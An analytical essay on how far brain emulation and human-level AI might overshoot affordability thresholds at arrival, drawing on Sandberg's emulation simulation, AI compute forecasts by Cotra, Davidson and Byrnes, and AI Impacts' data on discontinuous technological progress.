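In the simulation, the median arrival date is 2064 among scenarios where brain emulation arrives. Half of these arrivals fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% come before 2040. In 20% of all scenarios, emulation never arrives because the price of computing levels off before any project can afford enough of it. When these are included, the date by which emulation has arrived in half of all scenarios is somewhere between 2064 and 2080.

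Hardware is the last requirement met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These must be shares of only the scenarios that end in an emulation, because the three shares also add up to 100% in another of Sandberg's runs where hardware never suffices in 51% of all scenarios. Hardware comes last in only 32% in that run.

Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, and describes this as roughly the protein level. But the 2008 estimate for that level is 10²⁶ FLOPS, which is only about 10²⁰ MIPS. The published description doesn't make clear whether the mistake is only in the label or also in the simulation. A wrong label wouldn't affect the results, but if the simulation itself compared FLOPS with MIPS, it overstated the cost of every emulation by a factor of about a million, and the true overshoots would be larger.

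For hardware-limited arrivals, the budgets determine the range of overshoots. The emulation arrives in the year when the whole budget buys exactly one copy, so a copy costs as much as the budget. With a threshold of $1 million, the overshoot is $1 million divided by the budget. Budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion, so the overshoot ranges from 1 down to 0.001. The upper limit of 1 comes from the choice of smallest budget, not from any property of brains or computers. Within the range, high values are probably more common than low ones, because a project with little money waits longer for hardware, and everything else is more likely to be ready by then.

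Since 56% of arrivals are hardware-limited, more than half have an overshoot of 1 or less, so the median emulation in this model is barely affordable at best.

The tail comes from the arrivals in which scanning or neuroscience is the last to be ready. Sandberg plots every arrival by date and overshoot and draws a contour around the densest half of the points, which lies below an overshoot of 1,000. That offers limited reassurance, because 56% of the points can't exceed 1. The points outside the contour are spread very widely, and Sandberg writes that the "25% percentile" reaches several billion and the "10% percentile" 10¹⁶.

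The wording is ambiguous. It could mean that a quarter of all arrivals have an overshoot above several billion and a tenth above 10¹⁶. It could also give the highest overshoot reached by wider contours on the same plot, which leave a quarter or a tenth of the points outside. Points outside a contour can lie in any direction, so the share above several billion would then be smaller than a quarter, perhaps much smaller. Or the percentages might apply only to arrivals in which scanning or neuroscience came last, which would make them about 11% and 4% of all arrivals. On any of these readings, at most a quarter of arrivals exceed several billion and at most a tenth exceed 10¹⁶, so the paper supports the percentages as upper bounds but not as exact probabilities.

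### Where the tail comes from

When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the size of the project's budget drops out. Overshoot depends only on what $1 million buys at arrival and how much computing the brain requires:

overshoot = $1 million × MIPS per dollar at arrival ÷ MIPS per emulation

The requirement varies by seven orders of magnitude between levels 4 and 6, but the price of computing varies far more. For 2100, the median curve gives 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS per dollar, with a 90% range from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶, or 37 orders of magnitude. The table applies these figures to a level-5 emulation that arrives in 2100 because neuroscience progressed slowly.

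| Hardware curve | Cost of one emulation in 2100 | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $7.7 million | 0.13 |
| Median | about a thousandth of a cent | 77 billion |
| 95th percentile | 3 × 10⁻³¹ dollars | 3 × 10³⁶ |

In this model, average hardware and late neuroscience are therefore enough to produce an overshoot of many billions, even without an unusually simple brain.

The curves spread so widely because it is very hard to estimate where an S-curve will level off from data that have not begun to do so. Two curves can fit the past almost equally well and still end up many orders of magnitude apart, and small differences in which data points are randomly selected determine which one is fitted. The 37 orders of magnitude mostly reflect this weakness of the method rather than evidence that computing could become that cheap.

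Some of the curves are physically absurd. At the 95th percentile, a dollar in 2100 buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second, and one curve in twenty ends up higher. Even at the theoretical limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer to reach the 95th-percentile figure.

Even on the median curve, Landauer's limit implies that a dollar's worth of hardware in 2100 would draw more than two megawatts if each instruction erased a single bit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it would cost over $200 an hour. Sandberg forecast energy efficiency separately and found that the scenarios increasingly approach or pass the limit after 2050, when the trend would slow without reversible computing. But the model leaves out the cost of energy, so the limit does not reduce the overshoots.

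Including a minimum electricity cost would cut off much of the tail. If a level-5 emulation erases one bit per operation, it uses at least $75 of electricity over three years, which limits overshoot to about 13,000. At level 4 the limit is 130 million. Overshoots of several billion would then require reversible computing, much cheaper electricity, or emulating the brain in less detail than the firing of individual neurons.

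Long delays also contribute to the extreme tail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. At those rates, a 30-year delay, which is one standard deviation for neuroscience in the simulation, increases computing power per dollar by five to eight orders of magnitude. The simulation draws the delays independently of hardware, so a scenario can combine extremely cheap computing with many decades of failure in neuroscience. If cheap hardware made discovery even slightly more likely, such combinations would be much rarer. Sandberg notes that the most extreme overshoots combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough, and leaves open how plausible they are.

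### Two other hardware forecasts

Sandberg also ran the model with hardware data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. The resulting curves are more pessimistic and closer together. The median for 2100 is 6.4 × 10⁸ million standard operations per second per dollar. The 90% range is 77,000 to 4.9 × 10¹⁸, which spans about 14 orders of magnitude instead of 37.

With these data, 51% of scenarios never produce an emulation, but the median arrival among the rest is slightly earlier, at 2059, because many scenarios with slow hardware are no longer counted. Neuroscience is the last to be ready in 51% of arrivals, hardware in 32% and scanning in 17%.

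This run suggests that the tail depends more on how cheap computing becomes than on the order in which the ingredients arrive. Scanning or neuroscience comes last in 68% of arrivals, up from 43% with the Koh and Magee data, yet the tail is milder because computing never becomes as cheap as it does with those data. For the level-5 emulation in 2100, the median Nordhaus curve gives an overshoot of about 0.06, and the 95th percentile gives about 490 million. At the 5th percentile, a copy would cost $130 billion, which no project in the model could afford.

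Scanning or neuroscience comes last in about a third of all scenarios, including the failures, in both runs. The main difference between them is that many emulations that would have had to wait for hardware now never arrive.

The third run replaces the S-curves with pure exponentials, which have no ceiling. The median arrival moves to 2115, with half of the arrivals between 2101 and 2129. Hardware usually comes last, and most overshoots are mild.

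Replacing the S-curve with an exponential removes the limit on progress but delays emulation by half a century. An exponential has a single growth rate, so it follows the long-term average of the data. An S-curve can follow the faster progress after 2000 and continue it for decades before levelling off. The exponential would eventually overtake it, but scanning and neuroscience are usually ready long before then, so the date of emulation depends on hardware.

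Both S-curve runs have a heavy tail of overshoot, although its length differs enormously between them, while the exponential run has hardly any tail. This makes it hard to accept, for overshoot, Sandberg's conclusion that other data and curves don't change the results drastically.

Later hardware suggests which trends to trust. On the most optimistic trend in the 2008 roadmap, based on supercomputers, $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2019. On the trend for ordinary computers, that would take until 2042. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that El Capitan, a supercomputer from 2024, reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and that supercomputers of this class typically cost about $600 million. That is roughly 350 times the forecast price per FLOPS, five years after the forecast date. Supercomputer ratings use high-precision arithmetic, and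 AI chips offer many more low-precision operations per dollar, which may be precise enough for simulating neurons. Even so, the supercomputer trend was much too optimistic, and slower hardware progress makes the milder tails more likely.

### A permanent floor under costs

The economist Robin Hanson objected that an S-curve makes the cost of computing approach a floor and stay there forever. He was quoting the earlier version of the paper, which used the Nordhaus data, had its median at 2059, and showed costs coming close to the floor by about 2040. Hanson accepted that physical quantities have limits and that progress may slow. But he found it very implausible that costs would soon stop falling for good while computers remained far more expensive than brains, which seem far from optimal themselves. He added that if the money for such a project never grows, economic growth must have stopped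 as well.

The comparison with brains is the weakest part of the objection, because a computer that emulates a brain at the protein level has to calculate the behaviour of proteins that a brain simply grows. Growing proteins could always take fewer resources than calculating their behaviour, even if computers became better than brains at everything else. This matters much less if an emulation only has to simulate the firing of neurons.

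Hanson is right about budgets, but the effect is modest. At 3% annual growth, budgets would be about 13 times larger by 2100, a little over one order of magnitude. Some emulations would therefore arrive earlier and be more expensive. A $10 billion project that buys a computer as soon as it can afford one gets its first emulation at an overshoot of 0.0001.

The exponential run removes the floor on costs, so every scenario eventually produces an emulation, but it doesn't let budgets grow. It also changes the growth rate, so it can't show what would happen if costs kept falling at the faster recent pace without a limit. Sandberg acknowledges that a faster exponential would make scanning and neuroscience the bottleneck more often. He doesn't pursue this because one can get nearly any growth rate by choosing where in the data to start the fit.

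With a faster exponential, overshoot would keep growing as long as the science was late. Hanson criticised the model as too pessimistic about whether emulation will ever be affordable. If he is right, the tail of overshoots should be heavier than in the Nordhaus run he was criticising, at least until energy costs or physical limits intervene.

Sandberg advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses. Running 100,000 scenarios shows accurately what those guesses imply, but it can't improve them. He is especially doubtful about neuroscience. One would estimate how long a scientific problem will take by comparing it with similar problems, but by the time anyone knows which problems are similar, much of the work will be done.

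### Which ingredient comes last now

In the main run of 2014, hardware was the likeliest ingredient to come last. More recent evidence points to the science.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, could run a model of a worm's or a fly's brain. A model of a human brain would need a cluster about as large as the largest ones built for AI. Schons (2026), who led the project, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the simplest human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs, with around 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. Their simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time and had a fifth to a tenth of the real number of connections per neuron. The researchers also guessed the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show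 individual cells.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The clearest example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and according to Schons, one chip from that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Hardware therefore stopped being the obstacle for the worm about forty years ago, but the best recordings still capture only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes at a time, and nobody has an accurate emulation of it.

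Both scanning and neuroscience remain incomplete, but scanning has a clearer path to completion. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for small animals such as fruit flies. Schons estimates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron, which is about 10,000 times lower. Much of the present cost comes from people checking computer-traced neurons, and one recent AI tool reduces that work about 80-fold.

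Recording what the neurons do is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, so researchers would have to work out how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the ability to map wiring and to record activity. Sandberg's neuroscience delay represents the step of turning a scan into a working model, so neuroscience now looks most likely to come last.

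That makes an overshoot above 1 possible but doesn't guarantee one. Schons tentatively expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. If a GPU costs $30,000, the 20,000 GPUs for the simplest model cost $600 million today. With a threshold of $1 million, that is an overshoot of about 0.002. The table shows what the overshoot would be by the time the science was ready, at three rates of hardware progress. The two slower rates are the ends of AI Impacts' range for recent years.

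| Arrival | Tenfold every 5 years | Tenfold every 10 years | Tenfold every 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 42 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 2068 | 420,000 | 26 | 0.7 |
| 2098 | 420 billion | 26,000 | 53 |

The slower columns are probably the better guide. Sandberg modelled only processing power because computers would very likely have enough storage many years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for large brains. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about 4 years for processing speed, 10 for memory bandwidth and 14 for bandwidth between chips. These figures measure performance rather than price, but they suggest that the cost of an emulation will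 fall more slowly than the cost of processing power. The largest value in the table is also unrealistic because, without reversible computing, energy would limit overshoot at 10¹⁹ FLOPS to about 13 million.

Faster science would reduce overshoot by shortening the wait for emulation. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps a great deal, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps that often involve slow work with living tissue. If AI helps more than that, emulation could arrive while a copy still costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

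The computing requirement depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The 20,000-GPU estimate treats each neuron as a simple point. If an emulation also had to track the concentrations of small molecules, the 2008 estimate of 10²⁵ FLOPS would apply. That is a million times more computing, and hardware would probably again be the last requirement to be met. Small animals offer the best chance of finding out how much detail is necessary. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a similarly small brain within three to eight years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same range, but it draws on the same group of researchers, so it is not independent confirmation. With a working fly model, researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the model stops behaving like a fly.

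## How many AI systems could run at arrival

In Sandberg's simulation, a project that has to wait for hardware can afford exactly one emulation when it succeeds, so its overshoot is never above 1. Trained AI is different because most of the computing goes into training. A developer needs enough hardware to finish training within a few months, and the same hardware can then run a great many copies. Even if nobody could have afforded the training a year earlier, a copy may cost far less than the worker it replaces.

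### From training to running

Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations on training over 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware does about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The finished system needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. A copy that produces 10 tokens a second therefore needs 2 × 10¹² operations a second, and

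copies = (1.16 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 million

Ten tokens a second is close to one estimate of the speed of human thought. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, which implies that people think at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens.

The figure of 2 × 10¹¹ operations fits a system that uses 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for each token. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while learning from one takes about six. The number of parameters cancels out, leaving

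copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

A larger model takes more compute to run, but the compute needed to train it on the same text rises in the same proportion. The number of copies therefore depends on the amount of training text, here about 170 trillion tokens.

The developer could instead use the same 10²⁶ operations to train a larger model on less text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most ability from a given amount of training compute, the model would have about 900 billion parameters, and the training hardware could run about 630,000 copies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also estimate that there could probably be hundreds of thousands of copies of the leading systems of the time. Under the same rule, parameters and training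 text both grow with the square root of compute, so the hardware for a training run a hundred times larger, over the same number of days, could run ten times as many copies.

Calculating the overshoot requires the chip cost per copy. An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, the developer needs about 29,000 chips, which cost roughly $870 million at $30,000 each. That is $150 per copy for 5.8 million copies. If the threshold is $1 million per copy, the overshoot is a factor of about 6,700.

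### What shrinks the number

The calculation assumes that chips run copies of the system as efficiently as they train it, and that a token from the system is worth as much as a token of human thought. Both assumptions are doubtful for the first system to reach a new level of ability.

Training processes large batches of text at once, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. A running copy produces its tokens one after another, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each one. Operators can use each fetch for many copies at once, but every copy also needs memory for its own intermediate data, which limits how many fit on a chip. If the hardware achieves only 4% of its arithmetic capacity when running copies, instead of 40%, it can run a tenth as many.

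Long reasoning can shrink the effective number of systems much further. Recent systems often do better when they write out many intermediate steps. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI able to do all of AI research would need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Making several attempts at each task and keeping the best multiplies the computing needed per task again.

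The table applies these corrections one after another, with factors chosen for illustration.

| Assumption added | Human-equivalent copies | Hardware cost of each | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 million | $150 | 6,700 |
| Running is a tenth as efficient as training | 580,000 | $1,500 | 670 |
| The system needs 100 times as many tokens as a person | 5,800 | $150,000 | 6.7 |
| Each task takes ten attempts | 580 | $1.5 million | 0.67 |

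With all three corrections, a developer who has just trained a human-level system can't run it for less than it costs to hire a human. The hardware and the system are the same in every row.

Estimates for systems already in use fall between these extremes. Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* uses AI prices and hardware costs to estimate that an hour of expert labour takes about half an hour of H100 time, or two workers per chip. The uncorrected arithmetic gives 200 per chip. At Milkweed's rate, the 29,000 chips would do the work of 58,000 people at $15,000 each, an overshoot of 67. Sellers' profits may make the computing look more expensive than it is. But the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and harder tasks would probably take more computing per hour of human work.

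*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, discusses automated researchers that Anthropic ran for about $22 an hour each. $22 pays for at most about a million tokens, which equals around 21 hours of human thought at 13 tokens a second. Each automated researcher may therefore have used up to 21 times as many tokens per hour as a person.

A developer could also run copies on hardware it didn't use for training. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 20 million H100s. Much of it belongs to other companies, which could in principle rent it out. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The developer would have to outbid existing customers, so a sudden rush to run copies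 would raise the price of computing and lower the overshoot.

### How forecasts treat the number

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when someone will first be able to afford to train a transformative model. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. A single model meets this definition if it would have that effect when companies deployed many copies of it.

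Cotra estimates that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, counting each signal that crosses a synapse as one to ten operations and assuming that a synapse passes about one signal a second. Because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, her median estimate is that a model would need ten times as many operations a second. Three of Cotra's six methods then extrapolate from how training computation grows with model size, and give totals from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

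In this model, arrival is the date when the cost of training falls to what a developer will pay. The ratio of what the developer will pay to that cost, which could be called training overshoot, is therefore always 1 at arrival. Running costs don't affect the date, but the overshoot in them would be very large, because hardware that can do 10³¹ operations in 100 days could run about 120 million copies at 10¹⁶ operations a second each. Cotra also acknowledged that a shortage of data or suitable training environments could delay arrival until after training becomes affordable. Training would keep getting cheaper during the delay, which would raise training overshoot above 1.

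The original dates now look too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the forecast centred on the 2050s, and Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected AI algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the later estimate was 3 times. Including growth in hardware and spending, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

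Faster algorithmic progress brings arrival forward but could reduce the number of copies. If better algorithms cut the training requirement from 10³¹ to 10²⁸ operations but left the compute needed to run each copy unchanged, the training hardware could run about 120,000 copies instead of 120 million. Eth and Davidson expect training and running to become more efficient at similar rates, which would keep the number of copies about the same.

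Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models gradual automation instead of a single arrival. AI takes over some tasks before others, and its work on those tasks speeds up the research needed to automate the rest. The model calculates the amount of AI labour from the available hardware and the compute needed to run AI on each task, so each task has its own overshoot.

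Suppose AI takes over half of a job in 2030 and the other half in 2034, each time at the price of human labour. If the cost of a given task falls tenfold every two years, the first half costs a hundredth of its 2030 price by 2034. Automating the whole job then costs about half as much as employing a person, which is an overshoot of 2. A forecaster who looked only at the date of full automation would miss most of the fall in cost.

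Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox reran the model in 2025 with newer data from Epoch AI, it gave 2030. Gradual automation has also begun. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the research, and experiments still need computing power.

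Eth and Davidson's 2025 report defines arrival as the point when AI can do all the work of AI research. It calculates overshoot from the ratio of training compute to running compute, which determines how many automated researchers could run. Eth and Davidson expect that within a few years the hardware for a leading training run could run many millions of copies, compared with perhaps hundreds of thousands of human AI researchers worldwide. This advantage would come later if the first version had to think a thousand times longer than an expert. They estimate that the compute needed to run a system halves about every six months, so closing a thousandfold gap would take ten halvings, or about five years. Automated research could make this much faster.

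In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They chose these numbers to make "full automation" precise, since the term would also cover replacing each researcher with one slightly better system or a million far better ones. A company with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 900,000 copies running at human speed. The training hardware in the example above could run that many according to the uncorrected arithmetic, but only about a fifteenth as many at Milkweed's rate.

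Other forecasts calculate the number of copies. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor* does this formally, deriving the number from the computing needed to run one system. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, built on Cotra's approach but replaced its biological estimates with his own figures for the computing required.

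A forecast of the number of copies can be roughly right even if the system falls short of human ability. *Counting AGIs* quotes Davidson's earlier prediction that 3 million copies of GPT-5 could run in parallel, and 30 million of GPT-6. After GPT-5 was released, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, compared the tokens OpenAI could produce in a day with the tokens a person handles while reading, thinking and writing. One of their estimates is 7 million workers, and their summary gives tens of millions, though only on a narrow set of tasks. These digital workers were cheap, but they couldn't do a whole job, so the overshoot of human-level AI was still unknown.

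### If human-level AI needs little computing

By contrast, Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects human-level AI to run on something like one gaming graphics card. He doubts that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, will ever reach human level, however much computing power developers add, and expects researchers to discover a different kind of learning algorithm instead.

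Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units that he thinks all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet the same design let humans invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so at least one powerful method remains undiscovered, and Byrnes thinks it is fairly simple.

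The estimate of running costs comes from Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which counts 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals through the brain's synapses each second and treats 10¹⁴ operations a second as a conservative upper limit. An RTX 4090 gaming card does 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second and costs about $2,000. At roughly one card per copy, the overshoot would be around 500. With Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second, each copy would need 120 cards and the overshoot would be only about 4.

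Byrnes expects training to take little computing too, a thousandth of what leading models used in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s working at 40% of their maximum speed could do that in about two months, so a small research group could both make the discovery and train the system. If an H100 can run ten copies, the world's 20 million H100s could run 200 million.

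A longer wait would raise the overshoot further. Byrnes guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away. If hardware gets ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, an overshoot of 500 would grow to between about 1,000 and 160,000. The overshoot is a conclusion of this argument, but nearly all of it comes from the assumptions about how much computing the method needs and that no less efficient method will work first.

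One objection to the requirement, from a reader of Byrnes's estimate, is that only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, a pattern that graphics cards handle less efficiently than ordinary arithmetic. Memory is another difficulty. If a copy needed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 4,000 gaming cards. At $2,000 each, those would cost over $8 million, and the overshoot would be about 0.12. Byrnes's figure therefore requires an algorithm that stores its knowledge in far less memory.

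A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a much more efficient method may exist but argues that companies would find a less efficient version first, because new methods seldom work at full efficiency from the start. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing as the brain, and developers with large clusters could run it anyway or combine it with language models. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

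Byrnes expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, so the disagreement may change the timing by only a year or two. It changes the overshoot much more. If the first working version needs a thousand times as much computing as the gaming-card version, a copy costs $2 million and the overshoot is 0.5 instead of 500. Byrnes also describes a more extreme view, in which the first human-level AI barely runs on the world's largest clusters. If one copy filled a billion-dollar cluster, the overshoot would be 0.001. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* similarly expects someone to spend enormous sums training a human-level system long before it can run at a decent speed.

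Byrnes answers that he can't see what would hold the new method back between its first impressive results and superintelligence. He thinks researchers will make the algorithm efficient while it still looks unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could shorten. The commenter replies that making an algorithm efficient takes time, and points to chess and Go, where programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

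The reply is persuasive if a crude version of the method already does something useful when given enough computing power. AI companies spend billions of dollars on hardware and have a strong incentive to try such a version. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive many years after they first become possible, though he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

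But a large cluster doesn't help if the crude version does nothing useful at any scale. Byrnes compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof can be simple in hindsight and still take a very long time to find, and half of one may be of little use. If language models can help find the missing learning algorithm, the wait will be shorter and hardware will have less time to get cheaper. Even so, a method that ran on one gaming card from the start would still arrive with an overshoot in the hundreds.

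## What past technologies show about the size of breakthroughs

Byrnes's critics expect the first version of a new method to work badly, as first versions usually have. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives several examples. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa attributes this to teams improving whatever a milestone requires and neglecting the rest. For example, Alcock and Brown needed range above all to make the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. They flew a modified bomber along the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland.

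If that pattern holds, overshoot at arrival is usually below 1, though it may soon rise above that. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, then every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. The main exception to the pattern is the atomic bomb, which was a usable weapon almost from the start. Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically, and gives roughly even odds that at least one of the four patterns in the post is mostly wrong.

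### The AI Impacts investigation

Many of these examples come from AI Impacts' search for abrupt progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching images for graphs that showed abrupt changes. They then looked for a measure with usable data, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day.

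The size of a jump excludes the years that actually passed, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once counts as no jump. The researchers assumed that earlier progress was linear or exponential unless the data clearly showed otherwise. They also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the trend, since a point far from the trend line is not very surprising when the data are noisy.

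The current AI Impacts page gives these totals for 38 trends:

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events responsible | 63 | 29 | 10 |

One event can produce several jumps. Alcock and Brown's flight, for example, counts as a jump in both passenger travel and the delivery of military payloads. The other nine events in the strictest count include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the Pyramid of Djoser. Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

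The counts have grown over time. Grace (2015) reported "a couple of really big jumps" near the start of the project, and an earlier version of the main page listed 68 jumps in 17 trends. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) attributes the increase to better suggestions and a more systematic calculation, which picks up many jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph. The count of ten is probably more stable, since Grace would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three events.

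Jumps are much more common in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in trends that track how well a product does its main job. Sixteen of the 38 trends are of the first kind, and they account for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six are of the second kind, and they contain only two jumps, neither larger than a hundred years of progress.

AI Impacts looked for large jumps in cost, which is what overshoot measures, in books, cotton ginning, explosives and the treatment of syphilis, and found no clear ones. The evidence is thin in all four cases. Books became much cheaper after the invention of printing, for instance, but they had apparently become cheaper by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that cost might improve more smoothly than other measures because people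 care about it enough to search hard for improvements, and there are many small ones to find.

### From years to factors

A jump measured in years has to be converted into a multiple before it can be compared with an overshoot. If a measure had been growing by a factor of g each year, a jump of Y years puts the new version at g^Y times the trend value.

| Earlier rate of progress | 10-year jump | 100-year jump |
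|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 1% a year | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 3% a year | 1.3 | 19 |
| Tenfold every five years | 100 | 10²⁰ |

A "large" jump can be an improvement of only 10% in a slow field, while a sudden 50-fold improvement in computing can fall short of the ten-year minimum. This weakens some of the evidence for smooth progress. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in telecommunications, image recognition or chess, but telecommunications performance has doubled about every two years since fibre optics arrived. A ten-year jump there would be a factor of 32, so a sudden 20-fold improvement would not have counted.

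The threshold matters as well. Let R be the last record, T the threshold and N the new record, on a measure where higher is better. Then

N/R = (T/R) × (N/T)

The jump is the new record divided by the last one (N/R), and the overshoot in performance, as opposed to price, is the new record divided by the threshold (N/T). If the threshold lies between the two records, part of the jump is needed to reach it, so the overshoot is smaller than the jump.

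### Superconductors, aircraft and missiles

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are cold enough. A natural threshold is 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is a far cheaper coolant than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose from 35 K in 1986 to 93 K in 1987. At the earlier linear trend of 0.41 K a year, that 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years, so it came about 140 years early.

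The new record was 2.7 times the old one, but only 1.2 times the threshold. The rise from 35 K to 77 K accounted for about 102 of the 141 years. The record at ordinary pressure later reached 133 K and stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. That is still only 1.7 times the threshold. Even a room-temperature superconductor would have an overshoot of less than 4 on this measure, although its effect on costs could be much greater.

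Intercontinental missiles show the same thing with a bigger jump. In 1957 they cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, a factor of 35. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a high speed to cover a long distance at all. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, or 70% of the speed the missiles reached. A missile that could only just cross would have been about 25 times as fast as a plane. The missiles overshot that minimum speed by a factor of about 1.4.

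Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and they would be useless for crossing an ocean until they were fast enough to beat planes easily.

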